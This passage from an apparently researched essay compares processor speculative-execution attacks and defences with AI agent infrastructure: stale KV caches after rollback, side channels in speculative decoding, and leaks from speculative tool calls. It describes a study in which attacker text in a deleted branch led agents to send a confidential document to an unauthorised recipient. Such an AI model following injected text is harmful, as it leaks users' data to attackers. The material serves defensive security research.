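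When the two loads use different lines, the cleanup leaves the right one in place. An observer can therefore learn whether the discarded load used the same address by checking whether the line is missing. Restoring Waghmare and Sufi's text file erased another writer's work in a similar way.

Saileshwar and Qureshi had foreseen loads running in this order and wrote that the processor could detect this and skip the cleanup, but the code that Fu and colleagues tested removed the line anyway. To decide whether to reverse a discarded load's change, the processor needs to know both what the load changed and what other instructions have done since. Fu and colleagues suggest marking such loads so that the cleanup leaves their lines alone, but they did not build this.

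Their tool ran 2.8 million test cases on CleanupSpec in 18 minutes and found the first leak in about a second. Random tests of this kind cannot prove that a design has no leaks. The main tests also compared only the final contents of the data cache and a small table of address translations, so a design could pass them and still leak through timing.

### Waiting until the guess is checked

Hiding and undoing both let discarded instructions act on a secret and then deal with the effects. Other designs prevent the instructions from acting on it. *ShadowBinding* (Kvalsvik and Själander, 2025) compares two of them. Under Non-Speculative Data Access (NDA), a speculative load may fetch a value but cannot pass it to other instructions until the processor has checked the guess. Speculative Taint Tracking (STT) passes the value on but marks it and everything calculated from it. The processor can still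 add marked values, because addition reveals nothing about them. But an instruction with effects that an observer could detect, such as a load from an address calculated from a marked value, has to wait for the check.

In the attack on the 16-entry table, both designs let the processor read the secret but stop it from using the secret to choose an entry in the second table. No line that depends on the secret enters the cache, so neither design has to hide or remove one afterwards.

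STT and the standard version of NDA protect only data that the processor loads during speculation. If an encryption program loaded its key into a register before speculation began, instructions that are later discarded can still use the key in ways that leave a trace. Behnia and colleagues identify this as a gap in STT. A stricter version of NDA also protects data already in registers, but it restricts speculation more.

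Fu and colleagues found errors in the code of delay-based designs too. STT's simulator code let a write look up its marked address in the table of address translations, which left an entry behind. Other researchers had already reported this leak. The tool took almost three hours on average to find it, partly because STT's simulation runs much more slowly than CleanupSpec's. SpecLFB, a 2024 design, delays speculative loads that miss the cache. Its public code made an undocumented exception for the first such load in the queue, and one load is enough to leak a secret.

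Delay also slows processors more than early studies suggested. Simulations had predicted 8.4% to 10.7% fewer instructions per cycle. Kvalsvik and Själander implemented both designs in BOOM, an open-source processor, in enough detail to estimate how fast its clock could run. On the fastest version of BOOM, instructions per cycle fell by 18.1% with STT as originally described and by 26.4% with NDA.

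STT also slows the clock, because within a single cycle it has to trace its marks, one after another, through all the instructions that enter the processor together. With both effects included, the original form of STT lost 34.5% of the processor's performance and a reworked form lost 26.8%. NDA, the simpler design, lost the least, at 21.5%, even though it completed the fewest instructions per cycle. The losses grew with the speed of the processor. Kvalsvik and Själander estimate that the losses would be well over 30% on leading commercial chips, but their estimate is extrapolated from a much slower processor.

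Software can also impose delays with an instruction called a fence, which makes the processor wait until it has checked its earlier guesses. *dfence* (Davoli, Grégoire and colleagues, 2026) reports that putting fences everywhere adds about 300% to running time. A method called speculative load hardening, in which extra code blanks out values after a wrong guess, adds about 150% when it protects every test in the program. But software cannot detect every kind of guess. For example, it cannot tell when a read has run ahead of an earlier write to the same place. Turning off that kind of guess added as much as 56% to running time in their experiments.

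Davoli and colleagues propose a new instruction that holds back one chosen value and lets everything else continue. Its overhead on encryption programs averaged less than 1%. The overhead is low because the programmers have already marked which data is secret, and a checking tool confirms that the new instructions are in the right places. Few other programs have such markings. The experiment also used a prototype processor, and it covered guesses about tests and about writes to memory but left jumps and returns to other defences.

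The evidence favours delay over the alternatives, since an effect that never happened does not need to be hidden or reversed. But designers must decide what to delay and accept the slowdown. GitLab's proposal applies the same strategy to AI agents by holding back their writes, and its treatment of reads raises the same question of which actions are safe to let through.

### Cleaning the predictor in real processors

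Kocher and colleagues showed that an attacker can train the predictor so that another program jumps to the wrong place. The main defence in today's computers is to clear the predictor's records or keep different programs' records separate. Some versions do this whenever the processor enters the kernel, the central part of the operating system, and others do it immediately before each jump they protect.

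Researchers have broken these defences several times. AMD first recommended a fence before each jump, which proved too weak. It then adopted retpoline, which turns jumps into returns and supplies a safe prediction for each one. The Retbleed attack bypassed retpoline on AMD and Intel processors. Another attack, Inception, defeated AMD's replacement. AMD's next defence, saferet, sets up a safe prediction immediately before every return in the kernel.

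In August 2026, Trujillo and Yan pointed out in *TONTOU* that these defences all rely on a clean predictor staying clean until the processor uses it. There is always a gap between the cleaning and the use, though it may be only a few instructions long, and they showed that an interrupt can fall within it. An interrupt makes the processor pause its current work to handle an event, such as a timer running out, and the kernel code that handles the event can leave misleading records in the predictor. Defenders had treated interrupts as harmless noise because this code belongs to the kernel, not the attacker.

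On AMD's Zen 2 processors, with the latest defences switched on, Trujillo and Yan's attack read kernel memory at 5.47 bytes per second with 91.97% accuracy. In five out of ten attempts it found the file containing the administrator's hashed password, which took 18 minutes. This is nearly 2,000 times slower than Kocher and colleagues' test program from 2018, but fast enough to steal a password or a key. The attacker must already be able to run a program on the machine. Trujillo and Yan also caused wrong guesses in the kernel on recent Intel processors, but they built the complete attack only for AMD.

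Trujillo and Yan told AMD and Intel in February 2026, and both companies confirmed the behaviour. AMD said it planned to fix the problem with a kernel patch. Intel paid a bonus under its bug bounty programme but did not think a fix was required, because practical exploitability "depends on many factors". In *TONTOU* (2026), a notice dated August 10, Intel said that it had not observed a real-world end-to-end attack on its processors, that its existing guidance covered related attacks, and that it planned no further guidance. Trujillo and Yan object that this guidance does not mention interrupts and that the default defences in Linux do not stop their technique. They told Arm in April, and Arm put the attack in a category that it does not "actively protect against".

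Intel's statement is consistent with the research, since nobody has published a complete attack of this kind on its chips. Intel also has a reason to avoid unnecessary fixes, because they slow down every customer's processor. Saileshwar and Qureshi cite slowdowns of up to 50% from software defences already in commercial use. But a lack of observed attacks is weak evidence that there have been none, because Spectre only reads data, and Saileshwar and Qureshi describe such attacks as getting past a computer's protections "without detection".

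### A cloud service that relied on slow attacks

Cloudflare's Workers service runs small programs for thousands of customers, many of them in the same process. Within a process, only the rules of the programming language keep one customer's data from another. Browser makers faced a similar danger and moved different sites into separate processes, but Cloudflare kept the shared process because starting one for each customer takes longer.

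It relied instead on making time hard to measure and on detecting attackers. The clock available to customers' programs stopped while they were computing, and they could not build their own using parallel threads or shared memory. A detector monitored programs for activity typical of Spectre and moved any suspicious one into its own process. Its designers assumed that an attack would be too slow to leak anything sensitive within 30 seconds and would have to run several times. These assumptions were plausible when the fastest known attack on the service obtained two bits per minute.

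Schwarzl, Xiao and colleagues (2026), in *Remote-Timer-as-a-Service*, leaked data at up to 12 bits per second with 99.16% accuracy on Cloudflare's live system, 360 times the earlier rate. At that speed, an attacker could read a 32-byte key in about 21 seconds instead of more than two hours.

The frozen clock failed to prevent this because a program can get the time from another computer. Even a clock more than 1,200 kilometres away gave readings that were stable to within hundreds of microseconds, and Schwarzl and colleagues could enlarge the timing differences enough to measure them with a clock that coarse. The detector failed because the attack could finish within a single run, before Cloudflare moved the program elsewhere, and because some ordinary activity masked the pattern it was designed to detect.

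The researchers, some of whom work at Cloudflare, attacked only their own programs and took a login token from them. Cloudflare has since limited the memory that a wrong guess can reach, improved the detector and used a hardware feature to lock each customer's memory with a separate key. Limiting memory access is a sounder defence than freezing the clock, because it does not depend on the attacker being slow or measuring time badly. Cloudflare found no sign that anyone had exploited the weakness.

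## Traces of a rejected branch inside the model server

Servers that run language models also save time by keeping the results of earlier work. A model handles text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and produces one new token at a time, each depending on all the tokens before it. Hugging Face's *Caching*, part of the documentation for its widely used Transformers software library, explains how a server avoids processing those earlier tokens again at every step.

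In each layer of the model, every token has two lists of numbers, a key and a value. When the model processes token *t*, it computes a third list, the query *q*ₜ, and compares it with the keys of all the tokens so far. It then combines their values, giving more weight to tokens whose keys match the query well:

Attention(*q*ₜ, [*k*₁, …, *k*ₜ], [*v*₁, …, *v*ₜ]).

Only the query, key and value of token *t* are new. A token's key and value never depend on later tokens, so the server can compute them once and store them in the KV cache. A model attends to a token when it uses that token's key and value in this step, and it has no other access to earlier text. If the cache holds a passage's keys and values, the passage can affect the next token even if no written copy remains.

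Fu, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Capture the lifecycle*, put the cache for a text of 258,000 tokens on the model GLM-4.7 at 93 gigabytes, or about 360 kilobytes per token. Servers keep the cache between turns because an agent usually sends almost the same text again within seconds. Zheng, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Semantics, Workflows, and Infrastructure*, analysed 11.7 million requests to a large commercial agent platform. The median input was about 70,000 tokens, the median output was 188 tokens, and a median of 98.1% of the input was already in the cache. An agent working through tool calls by itself typically started a new request about eight seconds after the last one. *Continuum* (2025) proposes keeping an agent's cache on the graphics processor for a set time while a tool runs, because an agent that loses its cache may also have to queue again.

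Whether a rejected branch can come back depends on how the software decides which cached state to reuse. Some servers match the cache to the text of each request. *Automatic Prefix Caching* describes how vLLM, a popular program for running models, divides text into blocks and labels each block with a code computed from its tokens and all the tokens before it. vLLM reuses cached blocks for a new request only if their labels match those of the request's blocks, starting from the first.

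Other applications keep the cache itself and append each new turn to it. Hugging Face's *Cache strategies* documents this reuse for chats, in which one cache object passes from turn to turn. Reusing the cache this way is fast and works well as long as the conversation only grows.

### A deleted branch that the model still attends to

Suppose the purchasing manager's agent opens a web page while exploring a branch, and the page gives an unfamiliar address for sending price lists. The manager rejects the branch, and the harness deletes it from the transcript, the application's record of the conversation. But the harness keeps the same cache, which still contains the keys and values computed from the page. When the manager later asks the agent to send the new price list to the approved supplier, the model still attends to the unfamiliar address, though the request doesn't mention it, and the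 agent may send the list there.

A program can always cut back an agent's context, as *Revisable by Design* assumes, but removing text from the transcript does not automatically remove the data cached for it.

Zhang and Yang's *Aborted but Not Forgotten* (2026) tested how this affects an agent's decisions. The simulated agent had to deliver a confidential company document to the one recipient its instructions authorised. A rejected branch had mentioned a different recipient, chosen by an attacker. The delivery program could send the document to anybody, so the model's choice determined who received it. The attacker controlled only the text in the rejected branch and did not need to trigger the rollback or even know about it.

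To rule out leftover attacker text in the request as the cause of a wrong delivery, Zhang and Yang gave the model an identical final request in two conditions and changed only the cache that came before it. The stale cache included the rejected branch. They built the fresh cache from the transcript alone, after removing the branch. In every case they checked that the two requests matched token for token and that neither contained the attacker's recipient. They also ran the model after a full restart, and again with the rejected text openly included.

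The audit used one model from each of seven open-weight families, whose parameters anyone can download. The models ranged from 3.8 to 36 billion parameters. The attacker's text arrived as a retrieved document, a tool's result or a user's message, in three wordings that ranged from a plain statement to an order. This gave nine combinations for each model, or 63 cases in all. The stale cache led to a wrong delivery in 25 of them, and there were none with a fresh cache or after a full restart. Even the plain statement succeeded in 7 of its 21 cases, compared with 10 of 21 for the order.

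In all 63 cases, the stale cache produced the same outcome as leaving the rejected text in the request, because attention gives the model access to earlier text only through its keys and values. The figure of 25 therefore mostly measures how readily these models follow misleading text, and it would differ with other models or wording. For undo, the more important result is that deleting the branch from the transcript did not change the model's decision in any of these cases.

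The stale cache was also longer than the fresh one, which moved the final request to a later position. To check whether this could explain the wrong deliveries, Zhang and Yang kept the length the same and replaced only the tokens that named the attacker's recipient with neutral ones. None of the 25 wrong deliveries happened again.

The main tests always chose the model's most probable next token, so each case had one fixed outcome. Zhang and Yang also let the smallest model, Phi-3.5-mini, choose tokens with some randomness. It made the wrong delivery in 358 of 360 runs with the stale cache and in none of 360 with the fresh one. A wider set of tests added payments, emails, file deletions and uploads of login credentials. In the four models that had made a wrong delivery in the main tests, the stale cache changed 128 of 180 decisions.

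### The same failure in ordinary software

Zhang and Yang also wrote a small agent application that kept its cache between turns and handled a rejection by deleting the branch from the transcript. They did this because a stale cache built by hand in a laboratory might never occur in a real application. The application made wrong deliveries in 25 of 63 cases, the same number as with the hand-built cache. They then tested three of the models with the Transformers library's standard method for reusing a cache. The two that had failed every time in the main audit did so again, and the third, which had never failed, still made no wrong deliveries.

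A further test, on five of the models, used LangGraph's time travel to perform the rollback. This removed the attacker's recipient from LangGraph's saved record, so the framework had restored everything it was responsible for. The agent still made the wrong delivery in 25 of 45 cases. LangChain notes that model calls run again after a return to a checkpoint, but rerunning them does not help if the new call starts from the stale cache.

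LangGraph does not guarantee that it will restore a KV cache, and Zhang and Yang connected it to a cache they managed themselves. Each part worked as documented, but combining them caused the failure. A developer who inspected the transcript would have found nothing wrong. The wrong deliveries stopped when Zhang and Yang made the rollback restore the cache as well.

They also tried telling the same five models to give no authority to anything from a rejected branch, which reduced the wrong deliveries from 25 to 14 of 45. Phi-3.5-mini improved from nine wrong deliveries to two, but GLM-4-9B still failed in all nine cases. Nothing in the cache marks the branch as rejected, so the model has no reliable way to determine which text the instruction covers.

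### Three ways to restore the cache

An application can rebuild the cache from the transcript, remove the rejected branch's part of it, or restore a copy saved before the branch began. On the four susceptible models, each repair prevented wrong deliveries in all 36 cases. Each repair also affects only the session that needs it, so other users keep their caches.

Cutting the rejected branch from the end of the cache removes it exactly, because earlier keys and values do not depend on later tokens. Cleaning a processor's cache is harder, because a new line can push out an old one. But cutting works only when the rejected text is at the end. If a user deletes a passage from the middle of a conversation, the later keys and values may still carry its influence, because the model computed them while attending to that passage. Zhang and Yang leave this problem to other researchers.

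Rebuilding costs time because the model has to process the remaining text again. On one server, Zhang and Yang measured the time for *n* tokens as

16.17 + 0.0127*n* milliseconds

for texts of up to 960 tokens, and used this formula to estimate the cost for longer ones. They compared rebuilding one session's cache with clearing the whole server's cache, which forces every session to start again.

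| Setting | Rebuild one session | Clear the whole server |
|---|---|---|
| Shared service with 64 users | 101 milliseconds | 6,481 milliseconds |
| 32 long-running agent sessions | 2,301 milliseconds | 73,620 milliseconds |
| One user with 128,000 tokens of text | 1,620 milliseconds | 1,620 milliseconds |

The totals for clearing the server are the combined delays for all its users. The absolute times are uncertain, since the largest text is more than 100 times longer than any Zhang and Yang measured. They regard the times as lower bounds, because processing time rises faster than the formula assumes. The relative times are more reliable. Clearing the server causes a total delay of about one rebuild multiplied by the number of sessions, so it is a poor way to undo one user's branch.

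The table covers only rebuilding, and Zhang and Yang left timing comparisons with the alternatives to future work. Cutting should be faster, because the model does not have to reprocess anything. Returning to a saved copy also avoids reprocessing but needs more memory. For the 258,000-token text on GLM-4.7, a full copy would take another 93 gigabytes.

### Restored state and unchanged behaviour

Zhang and Yang use the term rollback consistency for what the stale cache violates, and divide it into two properties. Let *H* be the transcript without the rejected branch and κ(*H*) the cache the model would compute from *H* after a full restart. Let *K* be the cache that the session actually has after the rollback. The first property, attended-state rollback integrity, requires that

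*K* ≡ κ(*H*).

The sign ≡ means that the two caches represent the same attended state. The second property, effect-level rollback consistency, concerns what the agent does next. Write *f*(*K*, *x*) for the action that follows when the model has cache *K* and receives request *x*. The property holds if

*f*(*K*, *x*) = *f*(κ(*H*), *x*)

for every request *x* that can lead to a protected action, such as a payment or the delivery of a confidential document. Like the definition of residue, both properties compare the rollback with a session in which the branch never existed. They cover only the model server and the model's next actions, so a session could satisfy both after the agent had already emailed the supplier.

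If the model always picks its most probable token, the first property implies the second. The action then depends only on the cache and the request, so caches that represent the same state must lead to the same action when the request is the same.

Unchanged behaviour after a rollback does not imply that the rejected branch is gone from the cache. A model that sends every document to the finance department, whatever is in its cache, would behave the same even if the entire branch were still there. Three of the seven models in the audit, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B, Phi-4 and Seed-OSS-36B, behaved somewhat like this. They never sent the document to the attacker's recipient, although their stale caches contained the rejected branch in every case.

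But those models passed only the tests Zhang and Yang ran. A single changed decision can disprove the second property, but no finite set of tests can prove it for every possible request. The choice of tests also matters. Qwen2.5-14B made one wrong delivery in nine cases in the main audit, but the stale cache changed 11 of its 45 decisions in the wider tests. The first property is easier to guarantee because an engineer can establish it from how the software builds the cache, without predicting the model's responses. It also still holds if the model is replaced with one that is more easily influenced.

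### Servers that match the cache to the text

This failure cannot happen when the server matches its cache to the full text of each request. Once the harness deletes the branch, the request no longer matches the blocks computed from the branch, so the server ignores them. Zhang and Yang put vLLM and SGLang, another widely used server program, in this group based on the programs' public documentation. Applications that reprocess the whole transcript at every turn are also safe. The risk is mainly in applications that keep a cache open for each session, though Zhang and Yang do not estimate how many do.

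They did not test commercial model servers, whose internal caches outsiders cannot inspect. Anthropic describes a text-matched design for Claude Code, which sends the full context with each request. The server reuses cached work only for the opening text that exactly matches an earlier request, and it recomputes everything after the first difference. If the service works as documented, a branch that Claude Code has removed from the context cannot influence the model through the cache.

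The server may still hold the deleted text's keys and values in memory. vLLM keeps the blocks of a finished request until it needs the space. Fu and colleagues, who gave the 93-gigabyte figure, point out that the system storing these keys and values cannot detect when an agent has discarded part of its context. When they replayed agent workloads in LMCache, a common storage system, entries that no request would use again took up as much as 36.3% of the cache. They propose having the harness report what it has discarded so the storage system can delete those entries first. Adding these reports took 26 to 216 lines of new code in each of six harnesses.

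Until the server deletes these entries, they can leave the same sort of trace as a line in a processor's cache. A request that begins with cached text takes less time to process, so another user could guess a text, send it and infer from the response time whether it was cached. The guess would have to match from the beginning of the original request. This makes a long private conversation hard to guess, but less so if many conversations begin with the same standard instructions. vLLM lets an operator add a secret value called a salt to the first block's label, so that only requests with the same salt can share cached work.

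### What speculative decoding reveals

Speculative decoding is another way to make a model faster, inspired by speculative execution in processors. Typically, a small, fast model drafts several tokens, and the large model checks them all at once. The server keeps the tokens before the first one the large model rejects, discards the rest, and repeats the process from the new end of the text. Accepting several tokens in one round saves time. Wei, Abdulrazzag and colleagues (2024), in *When Speculation Spills Secrets*, put the speed-up at two to five times.

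The discarded drafts never appear in the answer, but the number of accepted tokens can reveal information. Chatbots usually send an answer as the model produces it. When the large model accepts several drafted tokens, the server sends them together in a larger packet, and when it accepts none, the packet contains a single token. Encryption hides the words but leaves the size of each packet visible to an internet provider or anyone who controls a router along the way. The pattern of sizes depends on the question and the answer, and stays similar when somebody asks the same question again. In ProSpeCT's example, a processor that guesses a secret value leaks information in much the same way.

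Wei, Gururaj Saileshwar (one of the two designers of CleanupSpec) and colleagues tested this on medical questions. They recorded the packet sizes for 50 known questions, up to 30 times each, and trained a classifier to identify the question from the sizes. They tested it on new recordings of the same questions, where random guessing would be right 2% of the time.

Accuracy depended on where the drafts came from and on the temperature, a setting that controls how randomly the model chooses its tokens. At higher temperatures, answers to the same question vary more, so the patterns are less consistent.

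| Method | Source of the drafts | Accuracy at temperature 0.3 | Accuracy at temperature 1.0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| REST | A database of existing text | 100% | 99.6% |
| BiLD | A smaller model | 95.2% | 63.6% |
| LADE | Token sequences saved during generation | 91.6% | 61.2% |
| EAGLE | The large model's internal features | 77.6% | 24% |

The BiLD results come from questions that all asked for the symptoms of a disease. On a more varied set of questions, the classifier was right between 34% and 74% of the time, depending on the temperature.

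A real eavesdropper would rarely have the exact list of questions. When Wei and colleagues reworded the questions, accuracy fell to at most 40% for REST and about 20% for BiLD and LADE. In another test, they trained the classifier on a separate list of 50 common diseases and counted a guess as correct if the disease it named had symptoms similar to those of the disease in the question. The classifier was right for 23% to 36% of the questions, compared with 6% for random guesses. This gives some information about a person's health, but most guesses would be wrong.

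The EAGLE test was the most realistic, since it used a cloud vLLM server more than 1,500 miles from the user. In that test, Wei and colleagues compared their method, which uses packet size, with an earlier one by Nicholas Carlini and Milad Nasr, which uses the time between packets. The earlier method identified the question in at most 14.4% of cases, because network delays disturbed the timing.

Wei and colleagues ran all these tests on systems they had set up themselves, so the tests do not show how well the attack works on a commercial chatbot. Carlini and Nasr provide some evidence that the timing method works on commercial services. According to the abstract reproduced in Schneier on Security's *Side-Channel Attacks Against LLMs* (2026), they could tell certain messages apart or infer the user's language on ChatGPT and Claude, and they identified the topic of a conversation with more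 than 90% precision on open-source systems.

Users can also exploit the pattern to learn about the server. With REST, any drafted tokens that the model accepts must come from the database, so a user who can see which tokens arrived together learns that the database contains them. Wei and colleagues recovered about 200,000 distinct token sequences in three hours from a database of 120,000 conversations. An operator can prevent this harm by drafting only from public text. *Speedbumps* (2026) studies a different attack involving rejections, in which inputs are designed to make speculative decoding less efficient and so slow the server down.

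### Hiding the pattern of acceptance

The most complete defence pads every packet to the same size. Wei and colleagues found that this reduced the attack's accuracy to 2–4%, about the same as guessing, but made the text portion of the packets 230 times larger. Total traffic would grow by a smaller factor, because packets also carry other data.

Padding of random length, up to 48 bytes, made the text portion five to nine times larger. For the original 50 questions, the classifier's accuracy fell from 65.6% to 3.6% with LADE and from 49.2% to 4.8% with BiLD. REST's pattern was so distinct that the classifier still identified 27.2% of the questions.

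The server can also collect the tokens from several rounds before sending them. With 20 rounds per packet, accuracy fell to about 10% for LADE and BiLD but only to 52% for REST, and users waited longer for each piece of text.

In October 2025, *NetEcho* reported that Cloudflare padded all of its traffic, while OpenAI and others padded the traffic of their web chatbots but not of their APIs, the connections that programs such as agents use. *NetEcho* describes existing attacks as ineffective on these API connections because the servers already combine varying numbers of tokens in each packet. Wei and colleagues' results for REST suggest that combining tokens does not always hide the pattern. An agent that does not need to display text as it arrives can avoid the problem by requesting each answer in one piece, so that an eavesdropper sees only the answer's total size and how long it took.

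## What outside services learn from abandoned tool calls

If an agent sends a web search before it is clear whether the results will be needed, the search company receives the full query and can keep it even if the agent never uses the answer. A server that discards drafted tokens discloses much less, because an eavesdropper has only a pattern of packet sizes to interpret.

### Why agents send calls early

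An agent normally waits for the result of one tool call before it chooses the next. Sui, Zhao and colleagues (2026) found in *Act While Thinking* that tools took 35% to 61% of the time their agents needed to complete a request.

Speculative tool calling uses this time. The software predicts the agent's next call and sends it immediately. If the agent then makes that call, the result is already there or on its way. Otherwise, the software discards the result and the agent continues as usual.

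Ye, Ahuja and colleagues (2025), in *Speculative Actions*, use a fast model to guess how the current step will turn out, then launch the call that would come next. In chess games between two language models, they made three guesses per move. One of the three was right 54.7% of the time, which saved 19.5% of the playing time. In a simulated online shop, the fast model guessed what a customer was about to ask and correctly predicted 22% to 38% of the lookups the request would need. Ye and colleagues also calculate a limit. If a guess is right with probability *p*, looking one step ahead over a long run saves at most

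*p* / (1 + *p*)

of the time. Even perfect, instant guesses would save only half.

PASTE, a system built by Sui and colleagues, predicts an agent's tool calls from patterns in records of earlier tasks. For example, a research agent usually opens a result after a web search, so PASTE can fetch the first result before the model requests it. Its best single guess was right at most 27.8% of the time. But PASTE sends several guesses when it has spare computing capacity, and at least one was right for up to 93.8% of tool calls. Sending more guesses makes a correct one more likely but also increases the number discarded. Average task time fell by up to 48.5% compared with two older systems, although the average speed-up across all the tests was only 1.25 to 1.32 times.

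Voice assistants have even less time, because people expect an answer within about a second. *Speculative Interaction Agents* (Hooper, Kang and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent that starts making calls before the user has finished speaking. Starting early made the agent 1.3 to 1.7 times faster with a commercial OpenAI service and 1.6 to 2.2 times faster with small models, while accuracy fell by 0.6 to 3.5 percentage points. People often correct themselves as they speak, so an outside service could receive a request that the user takes back before the end of the sentence.

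The gains are much smaller when the model itself is slow. *ETA* (Mitra, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) tested a model that reasons at length before each action, and tools took up only 4.1% of its running time. Hiding all of that time would make the agent 1.043 times as fast. *ETA* achieved a speed-up of 1.33 times by also using the guesses to cut the reasoning short once the model seemed to have settled on a call that the software had already sent.

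### What "lossless" promises

Ye and colleagues call their method lossless, meaning the final outcome is no worse than if the agent had worked step by step. Mitra and colleagues use the word because the agent never sees the result of a wrong guess. Both claims are about the agent's work, not what other people learn from the wrong guesses.

The guarantee in "Speculative Actions" assumes that abandoned calls have no externally visible side effects, or that the software can roll them back. Ye and colleagues consider this true in practice for many outside services, including web search and email lookup. This holds in that a search does not change the web, but the company that runs the search engine can see the query.

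Most designs send a call early only if it wouldn't change anything. Hooper and colleagues run read-only tools on a guess and hold back the rest until the user has finished and the plan has settled. In *Trajectory-Level Speculation with Semantic Verification for Tool-Using Agents*, by Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026), a small model carries out lookups as it drafts a plan, but it must stop at the first action that would change something and wait for a larger model to review the draft. On customer-service tasks, this took 41% to 54% as long as having the large model write every step. *SPECMEM* (2026) likewise treats a wrong guess at a read-only call as only wasted work.

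PASTE shows how this rule can hide a disclosure. It lets operators choose which tools may run on a guess, and its sample settings allow web searches to run in full. In tests, PASTE stopped 602 potentially harmful actions among more than 20,000 speculative ones. Sui and colleagues conclude that speculative actions become externally visible only after the agent confirms them. That may be true of changes to files or accounts, but a speculative web search reaches an outside company before the agent confirms it.

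Spectre is a reason not to assume that read-only tool calls are safe to abandon, because its discarded instructions only read memory, yet they leave traces in the cache that an attacker can detect by timing. A search company doesn't need to time a cache to learn what an agent was looking for, because the agent sends it the query directly.

### The extra exposure

In *Ghost Tool Calls*, Mohammadi, Klein and colleagues (2026) coin the title term for tool calls that the software sends on a guess, that an outside observer can detect, and that the agent then abandons. They also define a measure of how much a ghost tool call reveals beyond what the observer would have learned anyway.

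Let *S* be the list of all the calls the software issued and *C* the list of those the agent committed to and used. An observer *i* sees only part of each list, written *O*ᵢ(*S*) and *O*ᵢ(*C*). A search company sees the queries it receives, for instance, but not those sent to its competitors. The extra exposure is

Δᵢ = *O*ᵢ(*S*) ∖ *O*ᵢ(*C*),

which means everything in the first record that is missing from the second. Like speculative non-interference, this compares what an observer sees with speculation and without it. *O*ᵢ(*C*) is the record the observer would have if the agent had never guessed, so deleting the ghost calls from the real record does not always reproduce it. A guess can also change the timing of later requests or use up part of a user's quota.

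Mohammadi and colleagues give the example of a tenant who asks an agent, "What's the penalty for breaking my lease early?" The agent sends three calls within a quarter of a second and uses only the first.

| Time | Recipient | Request | Used in the answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.10 seconds | Search provider | "tenant rights lease termination penalty" | Yes |
| 0.15 seconds | Search provider | "available apartments near me" | No |
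| 0.25 seconds | Loan-rates service | "current personal loan rates" | No |

The search provider now holds two queries, one about tenants' rights and one for apartments, each with the time it arrived. Without speculation, it would have received only the first, and the loan-rates service would have received nothing. Anyone who could combine the two services' records might conclude that the tenant is looking for a new home and needs to borrow money.

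The tenant never said either of these things, and they may not be true. The services have a record of the agent's guesses about the tenant, and nothing in the requests marks them as guesses. The tenant sees only an ordinary answer about lease penalties, so has no reason to press undo. Even if the tenant did, a rollback would restore only the agent's own state, which the software had already cleared of the two wrong guesses.

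A request can reveal information through its destination as well as its wording. If a hospital's agent searches the oncology collection, the choice of collection suggests a topic even if the query is blank. An observer may also learn from the order, size and timing of the calls. Even calls based on correct guesses can reveal something this way, because the service receives them earlier than it otherwise would have.

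Mohammadi and colleagues draw two propositions from this model. The first is that nothing the software does after choosing a branch can remove what an observer has already recorded. This assumes that the observer keeps its records where the agent's software cannot reach them. Most commercial services meet that condition, but a log on the user's own machine does not, nor does a service that records nothing.

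A read-only tool call can still compromise privacy through its wording, destination or timing if someone outside can observe it. Opening a file on the user's own computer normally reveals nothing to outsiders, but looking up the same information on a website reveals to the site's owner what the user wanted.

These two propositions matter because they imply that software has to judge a call before sending it, by what the call reveals as well as what it changes. Neither is surprising once stated, and the first is close to true by definition.

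### Deciding before the call leaves

Mohammadi and colleagues propose placing a monitor between the agent and everything outside it. For each call, the monitor makes one of five decisions.

| Decision | What the software does | What the outside service receives |
|---|---|---|
| Allow | Sends the call unchanged | The full request |
| Rewrite | Replaces sensitive details with general terms | A vaguer request |
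| Substitute | Gets an answer from a trusted local source | Nothing |
| Defer | Waits to see whether the agent chooses this branch | Nothing, if the agent abandons the branch |
| Block | Refuses the call | Nothing |

The monitor first blocks any tool or destination that is not on an approved list. It then defers guesses that the agent is unlikely to need, and rewrites calls that contain highly sensitive details. If the rules require a local substitute for an outside service, it uses one. It can also limit the number of sensitive requests per task and defer any beyond that limit. It allows the remaining calls. If the monitor lacks the information to decide, it defers or blocks the call. In the lease example, it could replace the apartment search with a more general query and answer the question about loan rates from a local source.

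Mohammadi and colleagues prove that this keeps forbidden information out of the extra exposure under three conditions. Every call must pass through the monitor before any other program receives its contents, including programs that log errors or retry failed requests. The labels that mark information as sensitive must be correct. Rewriting or substitution must remove what it is supposed to remove. Their prototype does not meet the condition on labels, so the proof does not cover it.

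Rewriting can also protect calls that the agent needs. USENIX's *Shadow Data in Tool Calls*, a conference talk summary, describes a home assistant that checks the weather at "my doctor's office" and so sends the exact location to another company. The speakers built a program that runs on a Raspberry Pi, a small, cheap computer, and makes such requests less specific before they leave the home.

### How much an observer could infer

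To measure the leak, Mohammadi and colleagues wrote 30 tasks, each with a hidden sensitive topic. The agent could search the web and look things up in documents, calendars, emails and customer records, all of which were simulated. The researchers then showed Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 the calls that outside services would have received and asked it to pick the topic from a list of 30.

The first experiment fixed which calls the agent would end up using, so only the ghost calls could make a difference. Each task ran three times. With speculation, services received about four calls per task instead of about one, and Claude identified the topic 97% of the time instead of 44%.

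A second experiment used 150 tasks and a language model that made its own plans. The researchers recorded the model's guesses in three runs of each task, then replayed the same guesses under 12 policies. This gave 450 paired trials per policy, in which only the handling of the calls varied. Claude had to choose from 150 topics, so its scores were much lower throughout.

| What the software did with guessed calls | Topic identified: 30 tasks, fixed plans | Topic identified: 150 tasks, replayed guesses |
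|---|---|---|
| Sent none | 44% | 8.0% |
| Sent all of them | 97% | 10.4% |
| Sent them, then scrubbed the record | 97% | 10.4% |
| Sent only those to approved tools | 97% | 10.4% |
| Sent only read-only calls | 97% | 12.4% |
| Removed personal details, then sent them | Not tested | 11.8% |
| Rewrote sensitive requests, then sent them | 53% | 2.9% |
| Used a local substitute | 42% | 0% |
| Random guessing | 3.3% | 0.7% |

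Scrubbing the record afterwards made no difference, because the services already had the requests. The list of approved tools didn't help either, since an approved search engine still receives the query. In the larger experiment, the read-only rule, taken from Hooper and colleagues, did slightly worse than no protection. It lets through searches and lookups, which reveal the most about what the user wants.

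Changing a tool call before it is sent does not hide its topic if the software removes the wrong information. One policy removed personal details, such as names, from the text before sending it. This did not help, because a query about a disease reveals the topic even without a name. In a small test with nine tasks, Claude identified every topic from the contents of the requests and the tool names, but only five when given just the destinations and tool names. Rewriting the requests worked because it made their contents more general.

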